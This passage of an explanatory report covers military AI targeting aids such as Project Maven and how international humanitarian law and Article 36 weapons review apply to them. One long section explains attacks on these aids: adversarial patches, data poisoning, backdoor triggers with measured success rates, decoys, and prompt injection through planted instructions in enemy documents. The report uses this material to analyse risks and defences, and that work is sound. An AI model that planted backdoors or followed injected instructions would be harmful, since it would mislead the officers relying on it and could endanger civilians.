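# Security requirements for military AI systems under legal review

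## What are military AI targeting aids, and which law governs them?

A military AI targeting aid is software that uses artificial intelligence to help military personnel choose what or whom to attack. It may pick out vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets, or propose which aircraft should strike a target. A person still makes the decision. Targeting aids belong to a larger class called AI decision-support systems, which inform or advise a human decision without carrying it out. Armed forces also use these systems for routine work such as managing supplies. International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting, governs every attack that involves a targeting aid. Many of its rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article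 36 of the treaty also requires states to check that new weapons are legal before using them.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates military decision-support systems to the 1970s. The early ones followed rules that people wrote. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same answer, and anyone can check the formula. Newer systems learn from data instead. Engineers show a model many images with labels such as "tank" or "truck", and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Engineers don't write a rule for "tank", so there is none to check for mistakes.

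### The targeting cycle

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle, and each doctrine divides it a little differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condensed several published doctrines into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Suppose an enemy is shelling a town.

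In the first phase, commanders set the goal, here to stop the shelling. In the second, staff collect and sift intelligence from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted calls. They identify the guns and the trucks that supply them, put both on a target list, and work out which weapon suits each target. In the third, the mission itself, a crew or a command post finds the target again, confirms it and attacks. In the fourth, analysts look at what the strike did and whether the guns have stopped. The phases overlap, and people often return to another phase because of what they learn in the current one.

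AI could in principle help anywhere in the targeting cycle, but Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that its use for setting overall goals was still more hope than fact, and that the present and near-future uses lay in the other phases. During a mission, an aid can track a target or compare courses of action, and afterwards it can help to estimate the damage. An aid can describe (this image contains a truck), predict (the convoy will probably reach the bridge by noon) or recommend (strike this truck first, with that aircraft). Wood and colleagues treat the processing of intelligence separately from the nomination of targets. The distinction matters because putting an object on a target list is much closer to a military judgement than labelling it is, and the nomination may well depend on a label produced by another model.

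Unlike a targeting aid, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It works only in the mission phase of the targeting cycle, but its mistakes can lead directly to a strike, whereas a targeting aid's mistakes cause harm only if a person accepts the wrong output and acts on it.

Human review of an aid's recommendations is sometimes a solid safeguard, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that an aid which ranks targets also influences which ones its user looks at, and that people tend to trust an automated answer over their own reasoning (automation bias). A person who checks a recommendation against a display filtered by the same software is not making a very independent check. A change of setting can also turn a system that leaves the decision to engage to a person into one that does not. The US Patriot air-defence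 missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator.

### Project Maven

The best-documented targeting aid is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 because its aircraft and satellites were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software that would detect, tag and track objects and people in the footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, dates the first uses in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. The investigation draws partly on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Google, the original technology partner, left in 2018 after protests about its role, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

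Maven's two main parts are a set of computer-vision models that find objects in images and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform, which combines the detections with other data on a shared map. According to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), that other data includes troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains.

DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration of the platform in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. A few mouse clicks turn something on the map into a "detection", which moves into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action, and officials work with it to find the best asset for striking the target. They select one approach and move to carrying it out, all in the same system. These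 steps cover most of the cycle's second phase and part of the third. DefenseScoop reports that the system cuts the time between sensing a target and shooting at it from hours to minutes or less.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the military was using it in every combatant command, the large headquarters that run US operations. At an event covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), senior Pentagon official James Mazol said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. At the same event, Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets, about 340 a day, in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Stanley did not specify how many of those targets the software had proposed,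 and "helping" could include many other tasks. From 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at all its echelons, and the Pentagon's contract with Palantir now has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March that Maven become a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own budget line, by the end of September 2026. Vincent, writing three weeks after that deadline, did not report whether the department had met it. Feinberg gave rigorous testing as one reason for the change. A former senior defence official, whom DefenseScoop did not name, suspected that the haste had left "a lot of flaws in there on the security side", but identified no particular flaw. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior official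 also worried that commanders might in time do their targeting directly off the platform, which had so far generated targets and passed them to humans for review.

Software can detect a vehicle correctly without establishing that the people in it are lawful targets, as one early strike shows. In October 2019, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two of the men in the vehicle, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He later told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. As far as anyone has reported, the software made no error,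 since there was a vehicle.

Shabibi also found that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there. But the number of strikes the algorithms aided is still classified, so the rise is weak evidence of what the software contributed.

### Three rules on attack

Three rules cover the legal questions raised by a vehicle like the one at Barisha. The rules bind the people who plan and carry out attacks, whatever software they use. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, but it accepts the core of all three rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

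**Distinction** is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against military targets (Articles 48, 51 and 52). Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If one truck is carrying shells to a battery and an identical truck on the same road is carrying flour to a bakery, only the first is a lawful target, although the two may look the same on camera.

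**Proportionality**, in Article 51(5)(b), applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker can expect harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a single mortar in the courtyard of a full apartment block would break the rule if it was likely to kill dozens of residents, while destroying the same mortar in an empty field would not. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on how many people died, so the source of that expectation matters a good deal. If a targeting aid wrongly estimates that the block is empty, the commander will weigh the military advantage against too low an estimate of civilian harm.

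**Precautions in attack**, set out in Article 57, apply before and during a strike. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. For example, if an aid marks a warehouse as an ammunition store based on week-old satellite images, and a drone is available to check, the staff should send the drone. If it confirms the ammunition but also shows forty workers arriving each morning, the staff should delay the strike until night if they can.

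### The duty to review new weapons

These rules apply to each attack. Article 36 applies much earlier, to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must "determine" whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that binds it, would forbid the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Article 36 is one of the few rules of IHL in force in peacetime as well as in war (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*).

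A legal review is meant to stop a state from fielding a weapon that its forces could never lawfully use, or could lawfully use only within limits that nobody has yet set. It requires the people building or buying the weapon to consider whether it is lawful while they can still change its design, restrict its use or refuse it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a guardian of the Geneva Conventions, recommends that states begin the review as early as possible and finish it before use. Its 2006 guide to such reviews adds that every state has an interest in them, whether or not it has joined the Protocol, because they help its forces to fight within the law. Some weapons fail the review however they are used, such as those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, which Article 51(4) covers. Most weapons are lawful in some uses and unlawful in others, and for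 these the words "in some or all circumstances" matter most. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises a human counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

### Accuracy, robustness and security

A reviewer who does examine a targeting aid will want to know how well it works, which involves at least three properties. In their list of known weaknesses of military AI, Blanchard and Bruun separate failure in environments that systems weren't designed for from exposure to deliberate interference, but test results often don't distinguish between the two.

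Accuracy is how often the system is right in ordinary conditions, meaning conditions like those in its training and test data. Robustness is how well it holds up when conditions change without anyone intending to fool it: snow on the ground, a dusty lens, a model of truck that was not in the training set. Security is how well it holds up when someone is trying to make it fail. (Machine-learning researchers often write "adversarial robustness" for a large part of this last property, which does not help.)

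The difference is easy to write down. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $D$ the range of cases that the system ordinarily meets. Then:

- accuracy is $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)=y]$;
- robustness is the same quantity for a different range of cases, $D'$;
- security against altered images is $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(a(x))=y \text{ for every } a\in A]$, where $A$ is the set of alterations that the enemy is able to make.

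The first two are averages. The third counts a case as a success only if the model withstands the enemy's worst possible attack, so its value depends on assumptions about the enemy. Even this overstates the model's reliability, because it treats the model $f$ as fixed, and an enemy who gains access to the training data or the software can change $f$.

A good score on the first measure is weak evidence about the third. Suppose that a detector correctly labels 970 of 1,000 test images of trucks. The 30 errors are scattered over odd angles and bad light, and such errors will be about as frequent in ordinary use. Now suppose that an enemy learns that a certain paint pattern makes the detector read a military truck as an ambulance. The enemy will paint the pattern on all its trucks, and the detector may then mislabel nearly every one, while still scoring 97 per cent on the original images. Testing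 in snow and dust would not necessarily have revealed the problem, because those conditions are not chosen to exploit the model's weak points.

The reverse trick is worse for civilians. If an enemy can make a bakery's flour truck look like an ammunition carrier, an officer who trusts an aid with an excellent record may in good faith order an attack on people the law protects. Article 57 requires that officer to do what is feasible to verify the target. Article 36 requires the state, years earlier, to consider whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Do those circumstances include enemy interference, and what must a state do about a targeting aid that works well until the enemy interferes?

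## How can an enemy change what a targeting aid recommends?

An enemy can interfere with a targeting aid at many points besides the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a programme on battlefield AI security at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, listed the weak points. They include the scene in front of the sensors, the sensors, the data pipeline, the communication links, and the model both during development and in use. Some of these points require far more access than others. An enemy can change what the sensors see by repainting its own truck, but needs an insider, a corrupt supplier or a break-in to change the model's files.

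*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists eleven major types of attack on AI systems. Some of them only steal information, such as a copy of the model. Theft doesn't change a recommendation, but an attacker who knows a model better is likely to find more ways to fool it (Saltini, 2024, *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*).

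### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack alters an object or an image so that a trained model misreads it. The model itself stays the same. In its standard form, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

- As before, $f$ is the model, $x$ the original image (here a long list of pixel values) and $y$ its correct label, say "military truck".
- $\delta$ is the change that the attacker adds, with one number for each pixel value, so $x+\delta$ is the altered image.
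- $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change, for example the largest alteration to any single value, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that size. Researchers often set $\varepsilon$ so low that a person would not notice the change.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label.

A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If the correct label is "military truck" and the model gives it 97 per cent, the loss is 0.03. If the model gives it 1 per cent, the loss is 4.6. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small. The attacker keeps the model fixed and looks for the $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible. To obtain a particular wrong answer, such as "ammunition carrier" for a flour truck, the attacker instead minimises the loss calculated for that wrong label.

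A tiny change can be enough because its effects add up across many values. A colour image 320 pixels square has 307,200 values. A very simple model might calculate its score for "truck" as a weighted sum of those values, with weights of about 0.001, some positive and some negative. If the attacker shifts every value by 0.01 (one per cent of the brightness scale) in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 307,200 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 3. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, that drop reduces a probability of 80 per cent to below 20 per cent. Random noise of the same strength raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so it typically moves the score by less than 0.01. A model can therefore do well on grainy images and still fail against an attacker. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but they often respond to small changes similarly enough for the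 argument to apply.

An enemy usually can't edit the pixels in someone else's camera, so it has to alter the object itself. The alteration covers only the painted or patched area and must keep working as the angle, distance and light vary, but it can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. In an early demonstration in 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled as a rifle, even after they rotated and flipped it. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, describes the experiment in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024).

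Google's software was a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. Drone surveillance generally needs a detector, which finds each object and then labels it. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) notes that detectors generally resist tiny pixel changes better than classifiers, which limits the use of imperceptible attacks. Recent work on vehicles therefore tends to use bold patterns.

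Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed such patterns and filmed cars from about 40 and 60 metres up. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. When software pasted the patterns into existing images, strips around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence that an object was present by 86 per cent on average, against 73 per cent for a patch on the roof. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better. In a street scene it cut the detector's confidence by 66 to 80 per cent, against 25 to 57 per cent for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect, while a roof patch moves with the car.

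The experiment used only three cars and YOLOv3, a fairly old detector. In the digital test, a random pattern on the roof lowered a standard detection score from 56 to 20 out of 100, while the optimised pattern lowered it to 6. Part of the drop therefore came simply from covering the roof with something unfamiliar.

Attacks also tend to succeed less often in the physical world than in simulation. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) developed a camouflage in a driving simulator and then applied it to a 1:18 scale model car. The camouflage on the model car succeeded 66 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the group of AI models under attack. That rate was lower than in the simulator, but still high for an attacker with many vehicles to protect.

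An evasion attack needs no access to the targeting aid. It may not need exact knowledge of the model either, according to *Adversarial Attacks*, an overview from the Canadian think tank CIGI. An attacker can develop a pattern on a similar model and hope it works on the real one. This is probably easier if the armed force built its model on one that anybody can download.

Defenders can add altered images to the training data so that the model learns to label them correctly. This helps mainly against the alterations they thought of, and Saltini warns that making a model more resilient often reduces its performance. They can also combine cameras with sensors that measure something else, such as heat. Human review helps only when the aid wrongly recommends a target. If a pattern makes a civilian truck look military, the officer reviewing the recommendation can examine the image and may well spot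 the odd paint. But the officer has nothing to review when a pattern hides a military truck, because the aid then makes no recommendation.

A false output can also distort the proportionality judgement. Kwik describes a pattern that makes a surveillance system report dozens of civilians around a military asset, so that the attacker wrongly concludes a strike would cause excessive harm.

### Data poisoning

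Data poisoning happens while engineers are still building the model. The attacker corrupts some of the training data, and the engineers unknowingly train a faulty model. The attacker needs write access to only one of the places the data passes through, such as a public image collection, a contractor that labels pictures, or a military unit's store of footage for later training.

In the simplest form of data poisoning, the attacker changes the labels on training data. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested this with two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained three simple types of classifier on 8,000 images from each collection and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. In separate runs, they gave random wrong labels to 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the training images.

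With 20 per cent of the labels randomly changed, the accuracy of one classifier (logistic regression) on the digits fell from 90 to 83 per cent. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 94.8 to 94.0 per cent. Random mislabelling is therefore a rather crude form of attack, because it either does little or lowers accuracy, the score that engineers watch most closely.

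An attacker can choose the errors more carefully, for example by labelling only one kind of civilian lorry as military. "Clean-label" attacks leave every label correct and subtly change the images instead, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

The main defences are to record where each image came from, check samples by hand, and keep a separate test set that outsiders have never been able to alter. The separate test set is easy to neglect, but if the same contractor labels both the training and test images, the same false labels can end up in both, and the model will score well for repeating them.

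### Backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding the trigger, such as a small pattern, to some training images and giving those images the same false label. Training rewards the model for using whatever predicts the label. In ordinary images that is the shape of a truck or a car, but in the altered ones the trigger predicts the label perfectly, so the model learns both rules. The attacker can then display the trigger whenever the false answer would be useful.

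Khan and Abusaqer ran this attack on the same collections, using a small white square as the trigger. The table gives the range across both collections and all three types of classifier. Attack success rate is the share of manipulated inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted, and clean accuracy is accuracy on images without the trigger.

| Share of training images poisoned | Largest fall in clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
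|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 points | 96.7–100% |
| 10% | 0.7 points | 98.8–100% |
| 20% | 3.3 points | 98.7–100% |

In several cases clean accuracy did not fall. On the digits, the random forest trained with 5 per cent poison scored 94.8 per cent, the same as the clean model to one decimal place, and gave the attacker's answer on every test image with the trigger. The attack's success rate was already close to its maximum at 5 per cent, so the experiment cannot show how little poison would have been enough.

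An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because it measures the wrong images. Let $q$ be the share of test images that contain the trigger, $a$ the model's accuracy on images without it, and $b$ its accuracy on images with it. The test then measures

$$(1-q)\,a + q\,b$$

If no test image contains the attacker's trigger, the model's performance on images with the trigger has no effect on the test score. Even if 10 images in 10,000 contained it and the model failed on all 10, the score would drop by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A bigger test set from the same source doesn't help, because the testers would have to include the trigger and only the attacker knows what it is.

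The experiments used tiny greyscale images and very simple models, and the trigger was always in the same corner. Military footage is much messier, and detectors are harder to poison than classifiers because they have to locate several objects as well as name them. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a backdoor can work almost perfectly while accuracy on clean images stays high, but not of how often the attack would work on a targeting aid.

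### A poisoning test on military vehicles

Public research on poisoning military detectors is scarce. For *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO had to collect their own data. Their dataset, MilCivVeh, has 1,456 images from public sources, with 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. They further trained two existing detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on versions of this dataset in which some images contained a coloured patch and objects falsely labelled "military truck". This choice of false label is the more dangerous one for civilians because it makes a car carrying the patch appear to be a target.

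The table gives the attacker's best result across nine patch sizes at each level of poisoning. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed objects and false detections. On clean images, the unpoisoned YOLOv3 scored 94.2 and the unpoisoned YOLOv10 scored 94.9.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | Highest attack success rate | F1 on clean images in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
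| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

This attack is much weaker than the one on digits and clothing, and much easier to notice, because nobody would accept a detector whose score had dropped from 94 to 71. Liezenga and colleagues also found that the poisoned detectors often labelled images without the patch as military trucks, sometimes as frequently as images with it, so the false labels may have caused many of the errors, with the patch playing little part. Their conclusion that military detectors are vulnerable to this attack holds only in a loose sense, because it is unclear whether the patch worked as a trigger at all.

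Liezenga and colleagues argue that visible patches are a more realistic military threat than imperceptible noise. Many published attacks require someone to add faint noise to the image while the system is in use. In a military system, that means getting inside a well-protected camera or data link, whereas an enemy can print a patch and fix it to a tank or a building. They add that testing would reveal poisoning that made a detector fail on a whole class of objects when no trigger was present.

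The argument is convincing for images taken in the field, but less so for training data, because developers may start from huge public collections that strangers can alter. Liezenga and colleagues accept that subtle poisoning already works against classifiers with much less data, and that it would be a far greater risk if someone adapted it to detectors. They also added their patches digitally, so nobody yet knows whether a physical patch on a vehicle would have the same effect.

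Their defence, AutoDetect, looks for patches in the training data before anyone trains a model on it. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learned from ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patterns badly. The method works as follows:

1. Pass the image through the autoencoder and measure the rebuilding error at every pixel.
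2. Slide a window of 25 by 25 pixels over the image and take the average error in each position.
3. Keep the largest of these averages.
4. Compare it with the averages from a small set of images that someone has checked by hand (99 images for the military vehicles). If it is higher than, say, 95 per cent of them, flag the image.

The researchers report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. AutoDetect reached 0.941 on the military vehicles, and 0.965 and 0.970 on two large civilian collections. An earlier method, PAD, reached 0.902 on the vehicles but only 0.633 and 0.725 on the civilian images.

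These figures come from test sets in which half the images were poisoned. In practice the share could be far smaller, and most of the flagged images would then be clean. With 100 poisoned images in a collection of 10,000, a method that correctly classified 95 per cent of both the poisoned and the clean images would catch 95 poisoned images and wrongly flag 495 clean ones. Reviewers could still check all 590 by hand.

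Small patches are a bigger worry. AutoDetect did no better than guessing on patches of 10 by 10 pixels in one of the civilian collections, scoring 0.503 with the standard window. At 30 per cent poisoning, a patch of that size also produced the highest attack success rate the researchers recorded against YOLOv10 (39.4 per cent), although they doubt that such small patches do much harm.

### False sensor and intelligence data

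An enemy can also give the model false information about the world without tampering with it or its training. A good inflatable tank may fool a tank detector that works as designed, because the camera records something that looks like a tank. The enemy only needs to place an object in view of the sensors or transmit a signal that they will pick up.

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) gives a first-hand example from Pokrovsk, Ukraine. On 5 January 2025, Maurin was in a command post there and made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a trench that Russian forces might already have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person leaving a bunker to check the trench. The Russians had been listening, and the call had revealed that they held the position. The call fooled people rather than software, and Maurin, who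 now runs a company that develops decoys, says the effect of such tricks on automated classifiers has been proposed but not observed.

Since 2024, Russia has sent foam and wooden decoy drones along with its armed ones. Each decoy carries a lens that returns a radar signal much like that of an armed Shahed. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up about half of the swarms. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. An aid that uses radar data to assign interceptors to threats could recommend the wrong shots even if every part of it worked as intended.

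The best defence is to compare sources that an enemy would have to deceive separately. If an object that looks like an aircraft is real, it should also give off heat, sometimes emit radio signals and have people around it. In 2024 General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, acknowledged that this makes deception harder. He said that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anybody, and asked how one could imitate an aircraft's signature and "pattern of life" (The War Zone, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*).

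Reports corroborate each other only if their sources are independent. If three intelligence summaries repeat one fake radio call, software that counts reports may treat the call as confirmed three times.

### Suppliers and networks

A targeting aid depends on many firms and connections, and an intruder in any of them could alter its output directly. A supplier could deliver a model that already contains a backdoor, and the buyer might have no training data to inspect. Kiribuchi and colleagues also list code injection, in which a model file carries hostile code that runs when someone opens it. They also list Rowhammer, an attack on the computer's memory that can change a model's stored numbers while the model is in use.

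An intruder may be able to change what a targeting aid recommends without altering the model. If the detector correctly finds an ammunition truck but someone changes the truck's coordinates before they reach the map, the aid will recommend a strike on the wrong place. Tests of the detector's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

These attacks require access to the system, for example through a stolen password, a bribed employee or a network flaw. Researchers disagree about how hard that access is to get. Liezenga and colleagues assume that strict cybersecurity makes tampering with images in use improbable. Saltini writes that defences are lagging behind and that adversaries are probably already working on such attacks, but names no successful attack on a military AI system. Both views are weak evidence about any particular aid, because the difficulty depends on how that aid is built and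 run.

Many of the defences come from ordinary computer security, such as limiting who can change what, keeping logs, and encrypting links. A digital signature on the model file lets the system refuse any version other than the one the testers approved. The signature does not protect against a model that was already bad when the supplier signed it, so a buyer also needs to know how the supplier made the model.

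### Planted instructions

Some newer aids use a large language model to summarise reports or answer questions. This adds a weakness that image detectors don't have. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can treat part of the material as an instruction.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses the example of a hiring tool to explain indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in something the system will read. An employer asks the model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV the candidate supplies. If the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV, perhaps in white letters on a white page, the model may follow it and recommend that candidate. The attacker never has to log in to the system.

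This weakness is especially bad in intelligence work because the enemy wrote much of the material. Captured documents, intercepted messages and social media posts could all contain instructions to the model. An analyst can weigh a false report against other reports, but a planted instruction could make the model leave out every report that mentions civilians in a building, and the officer who reads the summary would not know that those reports exist.

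Attacks of this kind have moved beyond the laboratory in civilian life. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) analyses EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and a malware sample found in the wild containing text meant to mislead AI tools that analyse malware. The malware is the closer parallel to an attack on a targeting aid, since an adversary planted text for a defender's analytical software to read. However, we can't infer from this attempt how often the method works.

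The US Army has similar concerns about the AI agents it plans to use to defend its networks. If adversaries attack the agents, "now we're exposed", an official said in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). Those agents would carry out defensive actions automatically. In Kwik's analysis, an attack on a language-model targeting aid instead causes harm by influencing the operator, which complicates the question of legal responsibility.

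The DataFilter paper proposes cleaning outside material before the model reads it. Filters that look for known phrases are unlikely to be enough. McHugh notes that a language model can turn many different wordings into the same action, and recommends classifying attacks by what they are meant to achieve. Limiting what the model can do and linking each statement in a summary to its source also help. The links let an officer check the summary's statements but don't show what it omitted.

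### What has happened in war

The clearest field evidence comes from attempts to confuse machine vision. In autumn 2023 Russia began laying tyres on the wings of bombers at its Engels-2 air base. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac, which The War Zone considers a likely attempt to lure imaging seekers away from the real bombers.

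In late May 2026, Russian trucks appeared with bold white stripes and swirls. A pro-Russian blogger called the paint "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explains in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes the trucks look unlike the classifier's training images. This method is cruder than the formula for evasion and requires no knowledge of the enemy's model.

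Nobody has published figures on whether the striped paint on Russian trucks works against AI-enabled drones. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) gives several reasons to doubt it. Infrared cameras may be unaffected, a human operator still supervises many of the drones, and the stripes make a truck very easy for a person to see. Ukraine could also train drones to detect the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

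Forces also use dummies to try to deceive the same sensors. In November 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that Russian forces were setting up false firing positions with mannequins to distract drones with machine vision. In December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a dummy launcher in plain view near real equipment that was much better hidden. Both reports come from Ukrainian outlets, and neither establishes that the decoys fooled a model rather than a person.

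The obvious response to new paint is to retrain the classifier, and both sides appear to be adapting. Humphreys expects any one pattern to have a short life, because the other side can retrain its classifier on thousands of images of it, and then the pattern will change again. Moore complained that retraining was too slow. If it takes six months, the enemy can put something new on the wings the next day. Moore wanted troops in the field to be able to label new images and retrain models themselves. This would help against evasion, but it would also give the enemy a way to poison the training data, since the enemy decides what those new images show.

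The evidence for the other methods is much thinner. As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of poisoned data, a backdoor, a tampered model or a planted instruction changing a targeting recommendation in war. This is only mildly reassuring, because armed forces have good reasons to keep such a failure secret, and a successful backdoor may look like an ordinary mistake to outsiders.

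DARPA takes a similar view on its programme page, *SABER*, which states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The agency's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories where the researchers had full control of the data and access to the model. SABER is meant to fill this gap by having teams attack real systems under realistic conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February 2026 that DARPA had given the defence company BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for part of the work. The exercises cover ground vehicles first and then drones, so even a thorough result would not show how well headquarters software such as Maven withstands an attack.

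## Must a system that only advises humans be legally reviewed?

Article 36 applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but Additional Protocol I defines none of these terms. According to Klonowska (2022), a researcher on military AI at the Asser Institute, the drafters left them open on purpose, so that a state couldn't avoid a review by redefining its new tools. But this leaves unclear whether software that only gives advice needs a review. In a 2017 joint paper, the Netherlands and Switzerland acknowledged that what counts as a "means", apart from weapons, was "up for debate".

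### What the three terms mean

Lawyers widely agree that a weapon is something a force can attack with, and Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. Some states also count software that deletes data or disables a network. A targeting aid is not a weapon in either sense, because a list of targets harms nobody until someone acts on it. States commonly also review weapon systems, which consist of a weapon and the parts that make it work.

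Lawyers long treated **means** of warfare as another word for weapons. In 2003 Justin McClelland, an officer who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces, widened the term to include equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force" that owns it. A mine-clearing vehicle qualifies because it lets an attacking force advance. Buchan describes this wider meaning as the usual approach today. William Boothby's *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare* (2013) defines the term more narrowly, as weapons, the platforms that carry them and associated equipment that militaries use directly to deliver force. This definition includes a rocket launcher but not a target list.

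A **method** of warfare is a way of using weapons or means. Buchan limits the term to general practices, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones, and excludes the tactics of particular units. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC considers a decision-support system a means of warfare if it is built into a weapon platform, and a method if it influences how forces use their weapons. Such a system could therefore need a review even if it did not count as a means.

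### Is the software an integral element of a weapon system?

Lawyers have proposed several tests for deciding what needs a review, and the tests' results differ from system to system. Three examples show the differences: a mapping tool that shows the terrain, a missile's targeting sensor, and the Israeli targeting aids Lavender and Gospel.

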